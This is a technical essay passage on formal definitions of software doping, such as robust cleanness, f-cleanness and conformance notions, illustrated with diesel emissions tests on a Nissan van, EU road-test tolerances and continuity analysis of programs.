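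D'Argenio and colleagues also made their toy controller run continuously. It now reads the last NOx measurement and adds a tenth to the dose if that measurement was too high for the current throttle position. The NOx varies at random by up to 10 per cent either way, so they raised κ_o from 1 to 1.1 and changed f from d/2 to d/2 + 0.3. The clean controller passes both definitions and the doped one fails both. The original doped controller failed at every throttle position above 1, but the extra 0.3 keeps the new one within the limit up to about 1.3, where it can emit 30 per cent more than the clean controller.

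### After an excursion

In this example, the distance between two prefixes is the difference between their last values. D'Argenio and colleagues call such distances past-forgetful. Under these distances, the two definitions treat a driver who briefly leaves the cycle very differently.

In this invented example, a drive lasts 20 minutes, about the length of the NEDC. The comparison is moment by moment, with speeds in km/h and NOx in milligrams per second. Let κ_i be 15 and κ_o be 1 for robust cleanness, and let f(d) be 0.2 + d/20. The driver stays within 5 km/h of the cycle for eight minutes, goes 25 km/h too fast for ten seconds, and then stays within 5 km/h for the rest of the drive.

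| Part of the drive | Distance from the cycle | Permitted NOx difference, robustly clean | Permitted NOx difference, f-clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 minutes | up to 5 km/h | 1 | 0.2 to 0.45 |
| Next 10 seconds | 25 km/h | no limit | 1.45 |
| Remaining time, almost 12 minutes | up to 5 km/h | no limit | 0.2 to 0.45 |

Under robust cleanness, the ten-second excursion beyond κ_i ends the obligation for the rest of the drive, because Definition 7 requires every earlier prefix to be within κ_i. The car may then switch off its exhaust cleaning in minute 8 and leave it off until the driver parks. Under f-cleanness, the obligation resumes as soon as the speed is back within κ_i, so the same car is doped.

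The permissive rule exists because a program may need to stop safely after a dangerous input. But it also fits Volkswagen's software uncomfortably well, since the acoustic condition, once off, stayed off until the next engine start. A defeat device that waited until the speed was more than κ_i from the cycle, and then stopped cleaning the exhaust for the rest of the trip, would still count as robustly clean.

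The f-clean rule can be too strict. If the hard acceleration leaves the catalyst at the wrong temperature and NOx stays 0.6 above the standard run for half a minute, the rule classifies the car as doped even if its software isn't designed to cheat. This happens because the distance compares only current values and ignores how the engine was running just before. A distance that also depends on earlier values could allow for a recovery period, but somebody would have to decide how long that period may last.

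A compromise is to keep the fixed tolerances but apply them only to current values. This uses the f that turned Definition 4 into Definition 2, which sets no limit beyond κ_i. In the example, the limit would be 1 for eight minutes, then there would be no limit for ten seconds, and then it would be 1 again. For programs that keep running, this choice is stricter than Definition 7, because Definition 7 also takes the past into account.

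D'Argenio and colleagues can still express Definition 7 as a case of Definition 9, but they have to build memory of earlier inputs into the input distance. Their new distance is 0 for identical prefixes, 1 if the drive differs from the standard input but has always stayed within κ_i, and 2 once it has exceeded κ_i, even if it later returns. The function f permits an output deviation of up to κ_o for input distances up to 1 and sets no limit at 2. In temporal logic, the output condition holds "until" the input leaves the tolerance in Definition 7 and "always" in Definition 9.

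### Braking two seconds late

So far, each comparison has matched a moment of one drive with the same moment of the other. Suppose the test cycle slows down by 8 km/h every second and the driver brakes two seconds late. The car is then 16 km/h too fast for almost the whole deceleration. This exceeds an input tolerance of 15 km/h, so robust cleanness places no limit on the car's emissions afterwards. Yet anyone who looked at the two speed curves would say that the driver had followed the cycle slightly late.

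The official rules allow for this with a margin of one second, but even staying within 2 km/h takes a very experienced driver. Dimitrova, Gazda and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance-Based Doping Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that consumer groups can't be expected to train someone for months before testing a car, and conclude that the method for detecting doping has to tolerate the driver's mistakes.

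Their method, which Biewer and colleagues extended in a 2022 journal article, uses three ways of deciding whether two signals are close. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be signals defined at the times in T₁ and T₂, let d be the distance between two values, and let τ and ε be the tolerances for time and value.

- The signals are trace conformant if T₁ = T₂ and d(μ₁(t), μ₂(t)) ≤ ε at every time t.
- They are hybrid conformant if for every t₁ in T₁ there is some t₂ in T₂ with |t₂ − t₁| ≤ τ and d(μ₁(t₁), μ₂(t₂)) ≤ ε, and for every t₂ in T₂ there is such a t₁ in T₁.
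- They are Skorokhod conformant if T₁ and T₂ are intervals and there is a strictly increasing, continuous one-to-one function r from T₁ onto T₂ such that |r(t) − t| ≤ τ and d(μ₁(t), μ₂(r(t))) ≤ ε at every time t in T₁.

Trace conformance compares signals moment by moment, as robust cleanness does with current values. Hybrid conformance and Skorokhod conformance come from earlier work on testing systems that combine software with physical processes. Hybrid conformance allows each moment of one signal to be matched with a moment of the other within τ seconds. Skorokhod conformance uses a function r, called a retiming, to stretch and squeeze the time axis of one signal until the two signals line up. The late driver passes both with τ = 2 and a small ε.

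Trace conformance is the strictest of the three for signals on intervals, and hybrid conformance is the loosest. If two signals are trace conformant, the retiming r(t) = t makes them Skorokhod conformant. If they are Skorokhod conformant, the retiming pairs each time t₁ with r(t₁), so they are also hybrid conformant. When τ = 0, all three coincide.

Of the two looser notions, only Skorokhod conformance requires events to stay in order. Suppose that on the cycle a car emits 3 milligrams of NOx in second 10, nothing in second 11 and 1 milligram in every other second. On a nearby drive, the values for seconds 10 and 11 are swapped. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the two outputs are hybrid conformant, because the peak and the gap each have a match one second away. They are not Skorokhod conformant, because a retiming would have to move the peak one second later and the gap one second earlier, and an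 increasing function can't reverse their order.

Biewer and colleagues call a reversed output of this kind clearly suspicious. I think that depends on what the regulator cares about. Both drives emit the same total NOx, so the order does not matter if the limit is on the total.

Hybrid conformance also ignores how long a value lasts. For example, a cycle might alternate between ten seconds at a standstill and ten seconds at 50 km/h. With a time tolerance τ of 10 seconds, a car that drives at 50 km/h but stands still for one second in every twenty conforms to it perfectly, if we ignore braking and acceleration time. A tolerance of a second or two allows for a driver who reacts slightly late, but a much larger one can accept driving that differs greatly from the cycle.

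Biewer and colleagues define cleanness by choosing one of these notions for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a system with one output per input, they require that, for any two inputs and any time t, if the inputs conform up to every moment until t, the outputs conform up to t. When they compare two prefixes, they may cut up to τ seconds from the start of each and move its end by up to τ seconds. Otherwise a driver who brakes late would fail whenever a prefix ended after the cycle brakes but before the driver does. With trace conformance for both inputs and outputs, the definition is again robust cleanness.

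Loosening the comparison for inputs makes the test stricter, because more drives count and the car has more chances to fail, while loosening it for outputs makes the test easier to pass. Dimitrova and colleagues wanted a strict test, so they used the loosest notion, hybrid conformance, for the inputs.

### Moving the output with the input

If the driver does everything two seconds late, the exhaust should also follow two seconds late. Suppose it follows 2.3 seconds late because the engine reacted slightly more slowly. Even Skorokhod conformance can reject this harmless result if the time tolerance for the output is 2 seconds. Raising the tolerance to 2.3 seconds would accept it, but would also accept an output that came 2.3 seconds before the standard one, which is 4.3 seconds too early.

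Biewer and colleagues deal with this by synchronising the retimings. They first find a retiming that aligns the two inputs, here a shift of two seconds. A function, Sync, then gives the retimings to expect for the output. In the simplest case it returns the same shift, so they compare the late output with the standard output moved by two seconds. A tolerance of 0.3 seconds is now enough, and it accepts only outputs between 1.7 and 2.3 seconds late.

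The tester has to choose the function Sync, because an output may run on a different time scale from the input. Biewer and colleagues warn that a bad choice can make a doped system count as clean. If Sync never moves the output, the definition is the same as before.

### Six drives in a Nissan van

Dimitrova and colleagues had tried hybrid conformance on recordings of earlier test drives. In one, the driver exceeded the 15 km/h tolerance by about 1 km/h, but the drive conformed when a time tolerance of one second was added. For the 2022 article, Biewer and colleagues ran new tests under conditions closer to the official ones. In November 2020 they put a three-year-old Nissan NV200 Evalia with a 1.5-litre Renault diesel engine on a chassis dynamometer. Before each test, they drove the extra-urban part of the NEDC three times and let the van cool down as the regulation requires.

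The input was the speed reported by the van's diagnostic system, and the output was the NOx that a portable instrument measured at the tailpipe, both recorded once per second. Biewer and colleagues compared only the NOx accumulated over 1,180 seconds. A second-by-second comparison is unreliable because the exhaust system sometimes regenerates itself at moments an outsider can't predict, and official approval is also based on the accumulated figure. They set the input tolerance to 15 km/h and the output tolerance to 180 milligrams per kilometre.

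The van emitted an average of 182 mg/km over two runs of the NEDC, the official test cycle, and this average served as the reference. It was more than twice the van's legal limit of 80 mg/km, and the van's documents stated 60.8 mg/km. Under the contract, the van could emit up to 362 mg/km on cycles close to the NEDC.

The team then drove three variations of the NEDC, twice each. PermNEDC reorders the three bursts of driving within each urban pattern. DoubleNEDC is two NEDCs in a row, so the second starts with a hot engine. SineNEDC adds 5 · sin(0.5t) km/h to the prescribed speed at second t, which makes the driver constantly speed up and slow down.

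For PermNEDC, Biewer and colleagues compared each burst with the same burst in the original order. For DoubleNEDC, they compared each half with the single NEDC, and the function Sync did the same for the two NOx results. For each of three time tolerances, the table gives the smallest speed tolerance at which each drive conforms to the NEDC. The NOx figures for DoubleNEDC are from the second half.

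| Drive | NOx, mg/km | Above the reference | Speed tolerance needed, τ = 0 s | τ = 2 s | τ = 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PermNEDC-1 | 392 | 210 | 16 km/h | 16 km/h | 11 km/h |
| PermNEDC-2 | 316 | 134 | 11 km/h | 7 km/h | 7 km/h |
| DoubleNEDC-1 | 382 | 200 | 15 km/h | 11 km/h | 9 km/h |
| DoubleNEDC-2 | 408 | 226 | 25 km/h | 10 km/h | 8 km/h |
| SineNEDC-1 | 483 | 301 | 18 km/h | 15 km/h | 12 km/h |
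| SineNEDC-2 | 632 | 450 | 13 km/h | 9 km/h | 9 km/h |

Five of the six drives exceeded the output tolerance, but three of those five don't count without a time tolerance. The clearest example is SineNEDC-1, in which the van emitted 2.7 times as much NOx as on the NEDC. Its speed was at one point 18 km/h off, so the drive is excluded when speeds are compared moment by moment, and the van passes. With a time tolerance of two seconds, a speed tolerance of 15 km/h is enough for the drive to count, and the van is classified as doped. DoubleNEDC-2 also counts with a time tolerance of two seconds, and PermNEDC-1 counts with three.

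Some verdicts are less secure than others. The first half of each DoubleNEDC is an NEDC with a cold engine, and these halves produced 229 and 207 mg/km, compared with the reference of 182. Averaging all four cold runs would raise the reference to 200, and DoubleNEDC-1 would then exceed the tolerance by only 2 mg/km. With 229 as the reference, only the two SineNEDC drives would still show doping.

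The excess NOx under SineNEDC is also the easiest to explain innocently, since frequent acceleration can raise NOx. Biewer and colleagues accept this but consider increases by factors of 2.7 and 3.5 too large for a trustworthy system. The excesses under DoubleNEDC are smaller but harder to explain. Many exhaust-cleaning techniques need a hot engine and none needs a cold one, so the second half should have been cleaner. Instead, it produced almost twice as much NOx in one drive and two thirds more in the other. Biewer and colleagues note that a timer counting down from 1,180 seconds would be an easy way to program this.

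In the PermNEDC drives, NOx stayed close to the reference during the rearranged urban part and rose in the extra-urban part, which the team had not changed. This is what one would expect from software that recognises a departure from the NEDC and then reduces the cleaning for the rest of the trip. Without the retiming, robust cleanness would allow this rise, because the speed in the rearranged urban part differs so much from the NEDC's that the obligation ends before the extra-urban part begins. An f-clean contract on current speed and current NOx would apply again in the extra-urban part, since the van is back on the cycle.

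## Choosing the distances and tolerances

Biewer and colleagues chose the contract for the Nissan van themselves. The same six drives could have produced different verdicts under a different contract. Barthe and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that every application needs its own distances. But the definitions allow almost any choice, including some that make the promise worthless.

### Distances that promise nothing

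D'Argenio and colleagues allow an output distance that is zero for every pair of outputs. Under this distance, no output is more than κ_o from the standard one, so every program is robustly clean, including the doped printer and the doped controller.

For inputs, the danger is a distance that is too large. Suppose a manufacturer defines the distance between two drives as 0 if they are identical and 16 otherwise, and sets κ_i to 15. Only the test itself would lie within the tolerance, so Volkswagen's software would pass. The manufacturer could still advertise an input tolerance of 15, the same number Biewer and colleagues used for the van.

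A tolerance can only be interpreted together with its distance. Multiplying both the input distance and κ_i by ten doesn't change whether a system is robustly clean, because robust cleanness uses the input distance only to determine which inputs are within κ_i of which standard inputs. An f-clean contract also uses the exact size of the distance. If the distance is fixed, changing the tolerance can change the result. For example, the doped toy controller passed when κ_i was reduced from 2 to 0.7.

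A real contract is more likely to have a loophole in one detail. For example, an input distance might add 100 km/h to the difference in speed whenever the driver turns the steering wheel in only one of the two drives. If the driver doesn't steer in the test, the contract won't cover any drive on a road with a bend. Some of Volkswagen's firmware checked the steering wheel for the same difference between tests and ordinary driving.

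### What the distance measures

Leaving a condition out of the input distance makes a contract stricter. The car tests compared only speed, so two drives at the same speed had a distance of zero whatever the temperature or altitude. This hardly matters in a laboratory, where the other conditions stay nearly constant. On a mountain road in January, the same contract would require the car to emit about as much NOx as it did in the test room at 25 °C, and even a car without cheating software might fail.

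Leaving a quantity out of the output distance makes a contract more lenient. Biewer and colleagues (2019) reported an earlier test of the same model of van, in which NOx rose from 180 mg/km on the NEDC to 584 mg/km on SineNEDC, while carbon dioxide fell slightly, from 189 to 182 g/km. The van would have satisfied a contract that covered only carbon dioxide.

If the input distance includes several conditions, somebody has to decide how they add up. For speed v in km/h and temperature T in degrees, one possibility is

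d_In = |v − v′| + w · |T − T′|.

The weight w converts degrees into km/h, so it affects whether the contract covers winter driving. Suppose the test took place at 23 °C and κ_i is 15. With w = 1, a drive at 5 °C is 18 away from the test even if its speed is identical, so the contract doesn't cover it. With w = 0.5, the same drive is 9 away, so the contract covers it if its speed is within 6 km/h of the test speed.

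A regulator could base w on how strongly speed and temperature affect the NOx of a clean engine, if it had that data. Giving each condition its own tolerance, for example 15 km/h and 20 degrees, is simpler. A drive that is 14 km/h too fast and 19 degrees too cold then counts. With the formula above and w = 0.75, a drive that differs in only one condition has the same limits, but this drive has a distance of 28.25, which is over the limit of 15, so it doesn't count.

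A tolerance for acceleration is harder to choose. SineNEDC's prescribed speed stays within 5 km/h of the NEDC's, but its acceleration differs by up to 2.5 km/h per second, or about 0.7 m/s². A contract with a separate tolerance of 0.5 m/s² for acceleration would exclude SineNEDC, on which the van emitted the most NOx. The manufacturer could argue for such a tolerance because frequent acceleration can raise NOx, but a regulator could answer that frequent acceleration is common in ordinary traffic.

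Averaging the output over a whole trip can hide a long stretch of high emissions. Biewer and colleagues measured the average NOx per kilometre since the engine started. Suppose a car has a standard output of 100 mg/km and a κ_o of 180, so its average may reach 280 mg/km. If it emits 50 mg/km for the first 11 kilometres, about the length of the NEDC, and 350 mg/km after that, it can drive another 36 kilometres before its average exceeds the limit. Most trips end sooner. An average over only the last 5 kilometres would exceed the limit within 4 kilometres of the switch.

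Shorter averages also have problems. A cold engine or a filter that is cleaning itself can produce a harmless peak in emissions, which a long average smooths out. A car standing in a traffic jam emits NOx without covering any distance, so its emissions per kilometre over a very short stretch can be arbitrarily high.

A well-chosen distance can also spare a car the penalties for being much cleaner on the road than on the test, or for having a very good test result. With a legal limit of 80 mg/km, both largely disappear if the contract treats all outputs up to 80 as equal:

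d_Out(a, b) = |max(a, 80) − max(b, 80)|.

Outputs of 20 and 70 mg/km now have a distance of zero, so two cars that emit 20 and 70 mg/km on the test are both allowed to emit up to 80 + κ_o mg/km on drives close to the test.

### Contracts that no product can meet

A contract can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a test has two standard speeds, 40 and 60 km/h, at which a car emits 100 and 500 mg/km. Let κ_i be 15 km/h and κ_o be 180 mg/km. A speed of 50 km/h is within κ_i of both standard speeds, so the car's emissions there must be within κ_o of both standard outputs. That means at most 280 mg/km and at least 320 mg/km, which is impossible, so the car counts as doped whatever its software does.

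The test results don't reveal the problem. The standard speeds are 20 km/h apart, which is more than κ_i, so robust cleanness never compares them with each other. The contradiction affects only speeds from 45 to 55 km/h, which nobody tested.

For a program with one numerical output per input, the general condition is easy to derive. Take any input i′ and all the standard inputs within κ_i of it. The output for i′ must lie between S(i) − κ_o and S(i) + κ_o for each of these standard inputs i. The ranges have a value in common exactly when

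largest standard output − smallest standard output ≤ 2κ_o.

In the example, the difference is 400 and 2κ_o is only 360. Raising κ_o to 200 removes the contradiction, but then the car has to emit exactly 300 mg/km at every speed from 45 to 55, which no real engine could do. If i′ is a standard input, its output is already fixed and must be within κ_o of the others.

The triangle inequality says that a detour is never shorter than the direct way: d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y). If one output o is within κ_o of two standard outputs, the inequality gives

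d_Out(S(i₁), S(i₂)) ≤ d_Out(S(i₁), o) + d_Out(o, S(i₂)) ≤ 2κ_o.

If the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, no output can be within κ_o of two standard outputs that are more than 2κ_o apart. D'Argenio and colleagues do not require the triangle inequality, and without it this rule can fail. For example, if the distance is the squared difference, then 100 and 500 are 160,000 apart, but 300 is only 40,000 from each. With κ_o = 40,000, 300 is within κ_o of both, even though they are more than 2κ_o apart.

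The inequality implies that two standard inputs within κ_i of the same i′ are at most 2κ_i apart, so a regulator doesn't need to compare tests whose inputs are further apart than that.

With two pollutants, there may be no output within κ_o of all the standard outputs, even if there is one for every pair. Suppose a contract uses straight-line distance for NOx and soot, and three standard outputs form an equilateral triangle with sides of 2κ_o. The midpoint of each side is within κ_o of the two outputs at its ends. But the point with the smallest maximum distance to all three is the centre, which is about 1.15κ_o from each, so no output is within κ_o of all three.

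A limit that grows in proportion to the distance avoids hidden contradictions. With f(d) = L · d, the standard outputs at 40 and 60 km/h may differ by at most 20L, so L must be at least 20 mg/km for each km/h. If each pair of standard outputs respects the limit, every other input also has a permitted output, provided the output is a single number and the input distance satisfies the triangle inequality. A regulator can therefore find any contradiction from the test results alone.

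In 2019, Biewer and colleagues defined a satisfiable contract for systems that run over time. They require the triangle inequality for both distances. Their definition has two parts:

- The standard behaviour must itself be robustly clean when one compares only standard inputs.
- Take any input sequence, any standard run and any moment k up to which the input sequence has stayed within κ_i of the standard run's input. There must then be some system that can respond to this input sequence with an output at k within κ_o of the standard run's output. This system may not introduce new behaviour: whenever an input is close enough to a standard input, each output must be within κ_o of some output for that standard input.

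Biewer and colleagues give an example of a contradiction in which the system produces an output on one standard input and stays silent on another, and an untested input lies exactly κ_i from each. They set the distance between silence and any output to infinity, so the system may neither respond to the untested input nor stay silent. A larger κ_o doesn't remove the contradiction.

A contract can be easier to satisfy when the same input has several possible outputs. Suppose the car emits either 100 or 300 mg/km at 40 km/h, and either 300 or 500 at 60 km/h. It then satisfies the contract if its possible outputs at 50 km/h are 200 and 400, because each of these is within 180 of some output at both standard speeds, and each standard output is within 180 of either 200 or 400.

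Every product fails an unsatisfiable contract, so testing against one is pointless. If a contract is satisfiable, Biewer and colleagues show that some system meets it, at least in theory. Their contract for the van could not contradict itself, because it had only one standard drive with one recorded output. A vehicle that always emitted that amount would satisfy it. If a regulator adds a second test cycle, the contract could contradict itself.

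### Grounds for a tolerance

The equipment's precision sets a minimum tolerance. Barthe and colleagues note that an embedded system's inputs and outputs are only as exact as its sensors and actuators, and they would base the "reasonable distance" on that precision.

For speed, driver error matters more than sensor error. The driver in the 2019 test deviated from the prescribed NEDC by up to 9 km/h. The prescribed SineNEDC differs from the prescribed NEDC by at most 5 km/h, but the recorded drives of the two cycles differed by almost 14 km/h. A κ_i of 5 km/h would therefore have excluded the SineNEDC drive, even though the driver was trying to stay within that limit.

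Repeated runs suggest a minimum for κ_o. In the 2020 tests, one cold-engine run of the NEDC was 47 mg/km above the reference value. With a κ_o below 47 mg/km, the van would have counted as doped on a repeat of the official test.

Normal use is a better guide to κ_i than these minimums, which do not show how far a manufacturer's promise should extend. If many people drive 20 km/h faster than the test cycle, a tolerance of 15 does not cover them. The choice of κ_o should depend mainly on harm. An extra 100 mg/km matters more in city traffic, where many people breathe the exhaust, than on an empty road, so a regulator might reasonably choose a smaller κ_o for urban driving. Learned classifiers raise a similar problem, because somebody has to decide how similar two people are before requiring similar treatment.

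### Who should set the figures

A manufacturer benefits from a small κ_i and a large κ_o. Publishing the tolerances, as Biewer and colleagues suggest, would put some pressure on manufacturers. This would probably work better for printers than for cars, because a customer who can't use a cheap cartridge loses money, while most of the harm from NOx falls on people who did not buy the car.

Buyers would also need figures they can compare. Suppose one car emits 70 mg/km on the test with a κ_o of 40, and another emits 20 with a κ_o of 60. The first has the smaller tolerance, but it may emit up to 110 mg/km under conditions close to the test, while the second may emit only up to 80. If the two manufacturers also used different input distances, the figures would be of little use for comparison. A regulator could fix the distances and κ_i for everyone and let manufacturers compete to promise the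 lowest maximum output.

When neither the manufacturer nor a regulator has set a contract, a tester can choose one that strongly favours the manufacturer. Biewer and colleagues argue that a violation of such a contract is still convincing evidence. Their κ_o of 180 mg/km allowed the van in the 2019 test to double its NOx emissions, but on SineNEDC the van exceeded its NEDC result by 404 mg/km. A car that fails with a κ_o of 180 mg/km also fails with any smaller value.

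The argument is strong for κ_o but weaker for κ_i, where a smaller tolerance favours the manufacturer. The SineNEDC drive was almost 14 km/h from the reference, close to the limit of 15, so the manufacturer could argue that a κ_i of 10 would have been fairer. Passing such a lenient contract is also weak evidence of good behaviour, because a car that emitted 170 mg/km more on every nearby drive would pass.

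### Tolerances on European roads

Europe's Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test has a legally binding tolerance. Since September 2017, new car models have had to meet its NOx limits as well as pass the laboratory test. The car carries a portable measuring instrument in ordinary traffic. The rules set boundary conditions that decide whether a trip counts, rather than prescribing a speed curve.

UN Regulation No. 168 sets the current conditions for on-road emissions tests. A trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes, split roughly equally between urban, rural and motorway driving. Normally the altitude may be up to 700 metres and the temperature between 0 and 35 °C. Extended limits allow up to 1,300 metres or temperatures from −7 to 38 °C, but the tester then divides the pollutants emitted during the parts outside the normal limits by 1.6.

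This resembles an f-clean contract whose limit rises in steps. The ordinary limit applies under normal conditions, 1.6 times that limit applies under the extended ones, and no limit applies beyond them. Altitude and temperature have separate ranges, so there is no need to convert metres into degrees. But the test compares the car with a fixed legal limit rather than with its own laboratory result.

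Until 2023, a conformity factor determined how far the road result could exceed the laboratory limit. DieselNet's *EU* page on road testing gives the highest permitted result as the factor times the Euro 6 limit, which is 80 mg/km for NOx from diesel cars. The second package of road-test rules set a temporary factor of 2.1, to be followed by 1.5, which the EU lowered to 1.43 before it took effect.

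| Stage | New models from | NOx factor | Highest permitted result, diesel car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Euro 6d | January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e | September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the first two factors in court. The European Commission had set them, but the limit of 80 mg/km came from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The cities argued that the Commission had in effect raised a limit it had no power to change. The EU's General Court agreed in December 2018 and annulled the factors, but left them in force for a transitional period. In January 2022, the Court of Justice set that judgment aside because the rules did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to sue. It did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

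The dispute is about what the tolerance is for. A factor of 1.5 protects cars that meet the limit if a portable instrument can read 50 per cent too high, but it lets cars pollute more if the instrument is more accurate than that. The factor of 2.1 was also meant to give manufacturers time to adapt.

Euro 6e made the first purpose explicit. According to DieselNet's *EU TCMV approves Euro 6e amendments* (2022), it redefined the factors as error margins for the portable instruments and cut the NOx margin from 43 to 10 per cent, in line with a report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2023) cites two of the centre's studies of measurement uncertainty. A diesel car that measured 110 mg/km on the road would have passed under the factor of 1.43 but fails under 1.10. The 10 per cent margin gives such a car 8 mg/km, so the 180 mg/km that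 Biewer and colleagues allowed the van was far more generous.

The next stage, Euro 7, has applied to new types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026. It will apply to every new vehicle a year later, including models approved earlier, but small manufacturers have until July 2030. Euro 7 leaves the NOx limit for diesel cars at 80 mg/km. The main changes concern brakes, tyres and batteries, according to Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026).

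The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The final result of any valid road trip may not exceed the Euro 7 limit, so no factor raises the limit itself. The result is calculated according to UN Regulation No. 168, and any allowance for measurement error would have to be part of that calculation.

Euro 7 also provides something close to the published figures that Biewer and colleagues imagined. A manufacturer may declare a lower maximum for NOx, for the number of particles, or for both. It must publish the declared values on a free website that requires no registration, and inspectors then hold the car to them. The same boundary conditions apply to every model, so buyers can compare the values directly. Declaring lower values is voluntary, however, and they apply only to driving within those conditions.

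Publishing the boundary conditions gives manufacturers another set of test inputs to recognise. The European Commission calls this "boundary detection". A car might clean its exhaust less thoroughly once the temperature, altitude or length of the trip falls outside the test range. Authorities looking for such software have to vary the official conditions, and the Commission leaves the list of variations open so that manufacturers can't predict them. Each series of tests must also include the official procedure, to rule out a fault or poor maintenance.

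For these varied tests, the authorities may compare the results with special thresholds "based on technical considerations" instead of the legal limits. The screening rules contain no figures for these thresholds, and the Commission's guidance on assessing the results is not binding. A manufacturer whose car exceeds a threshold can therefore dispute whether the tolerance was reasonable.

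## Continuous, discrete and mixed inputs

Whoever writes a contract has to choose the tolerances κ_i and κ_o, and the choice often decides the verdict. Continuity, an older notion of good behaviour from mathematics, needs no tolerances. A function is continuous if sufficiently small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. A regulator could forbid sudden jumps by requiring every emission controller to be continuous.

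### Continuity without tolerances

For a program S with one output per input, there are three versions of the idea, each stricter than the one before.

- S is continuous if, for every input i and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that d_Out(S(i), S(i′)) < ε whenever d_In(i, i′) < δ.
- S is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, a single δ works for all inputs i.
- S is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if d_Out(S(i), S(i′)) ≤ K · d_In(i, i′) for any two inputs.

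The condition must hold for every ε, however small, and δ may be as small as necessary, so nobody has to choose a value for either. Squaring is continuous on all real numbers but not uniformly continuous, because the same small step in x changes x² more and more as x grows. The square root is uniformly continuous on the throttle range (0, 2], but it has no Lipschitz constant there because its curve becomes arbitrarily steep near 0.

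In the 1980s, the software engineer David Parnas argued that reliable software is hard to write because programs are not continuous. The discontinuity usually comes from branches ("if this, then do A, else do B"), where a tiny change in the input can make the program do B instead of A. *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2010) nevertheless presents a method for automatically checking whether a program is continuous.

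The method relies on the fact that a branch introduces no discontinuity if both sides agree at the point where the program switches between them. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (2012), Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman's summary of the work, gives the example of a program that returns x/2 if x is greater than 2 and −5x + 11 otherwise. At x = 2 both formulas give 1, so the program is continuous. For each branch, the tool first checks that both sides are continuous, then uses an automatic theorem prover to check whether they agree wherever the condition can change between true and false.

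Loops are harder to verify, because a slightly different input may end a loop one round earlier or later. The tool has to show that the extra round changes nothing. It verified 11 of 13 standard algorithms, including several for sorting lists and finding shortest routes, but not Quick Sort. The method never verifies a discontinuous program, but it fails to verify some continuous ones, so a failure does not show that a program is discontinuous.

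Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues extended the method to Lipschitz constants in *Proving Programs Robust* (2011). They showed that a program has the constant K exactly when it is continuous and each path through its branches has the constant K. In the example above, the two formulas have slopes of 1/2 and −5, so K is 5. The tool found the best possible constant for 9 of the 11 algorithms. One of the other two finds shortest routes in a network of N links. Its true constant is at most N, but the best constant the tool could prove was exponential in N³, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

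A commentary in Communications of the ACM argues that testing works in practice because programmers naturally strive toward continuity. If no isolated input produces output very different from that of nearby inputs, a few tests reveal a lot about how the program behaves on the rest. This is why approval on a test cycle is reasonable for honest software. The argument does not apply to a manufacturer whose engineers want the car's behaviour in the test to differ from its behaviour on the road.

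### The doped controller has no jump

The doped toy controller switches between two NOx formulas, x/2 and x²/2, at a throttle of 1. Both give 0.5 there, so the controller is continuous. It is also uniformly continuous and Lipschitz continuous with a constant of 2, since the slope of x²/2 is x and the throttle ends at 2. A regulator who required continuity would approve it.

Looking inside the software would not help either, because the doped controller's two formulas for the urea dose, x² and x, both give 1 at the switch. If the regulator compared Lipschitz constants for the dose, the doped controller would even look better, because its slope never exceeds 2, while the clean controller's slope reaches 4.

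The match at x = 1 is a coincidence of the made-up formulas, but a manufacturer could easily arrange such a match. If the dose has to drop from 4 units to 2, the software can lower it along a steep straight line while the throttle moves by a thousandth of its range. The dose then changes continuously, and a driver would never notice the difference.

In a real car, the exhaust does some of this smoothing. Biewer and colleagues point out that even if a doped car switches its exhaust cleaning off abruptly, the NOx concentration in the exhaust rises rapidly but continuously. They conclude that continuity gives no reasonable guarantee of cleanness. Their argument concerns changes over time during one drive. If two drives are almost identical but only one crosses the speed at which the cleaning switches off, their NOx totals may differ greatly after a minute, which is a discontinuity.

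A tester would still have trouble proving that emissions are discontinuous. Suppose a car emits 100 mg/km of NOx on a drive at 80 km/h and 500 mg/km on a drive at 80.1 km/h. The manufacturer can reply that emissions rise steeply but continuously between those speeds. Another test at 80.05 km/h would only narrow the interval in dispute, because a continuous curve can pass through any finite number of measurements. Two measurements are enough, however, to show that a car violates a fixed Lipschitz constant or an f-clean contract.

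Requiring continuity also rules out many legitimate programs. Chaudhuri and colleagues examined software from a car's automatic transmission. It reads the speed and the throttle angle, and selects third gear if three times the speed is at most a limit, and fourth gear otherwise. The limit is 29 for throttle angles below 27 and jumps to 41 at 27. At a speed of 12, a driver who presses the pedal from 26.9 to 27 makes the car shift from fourth gear to third. The change is abrupt because there is no gear between third and fourth, and no one would call it doping. A lamp that comes on when the toner falls below 5 per cent is discontinuous for the same reason.

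### Every pair of inputs, or only pairs with a standard one

A Lipschitz bound with a well-chosen constant separates the toy controllers. With K = 1/2, the clean one passes and the doped one fails. This bound resembles the f-clean contract with f(d) = d/2, but it applies to every pair of inputs, whereas the contract only compares inputs with standard ones.

Consider throttle positions of 1.5 and 1.51, both outside the test range. A controller that behaves like the clean one on the test is f-clean if it emits between 0.25 and 0.75 at the first position and between 0.245 and 0.755 at the second. It may therefore emit 0.25 at 1.5 and 0.755 at 1.51, a jump of 0.505. The Lipschitz bound allows a change of only 0.005 between these positions. In general, if both distances satisfy the triangle inequality, an f-clean contract with f(d) = K · d limits the difference between two untested inputs i′ and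 i″ to

K · (d_In(i′, i) + d_In(i, i″))

for any standard input i. The limit depends on how far the two inputs are from the test and hardly at all on how close they are to each other. If every input is a standard input, the two requirements coincide.

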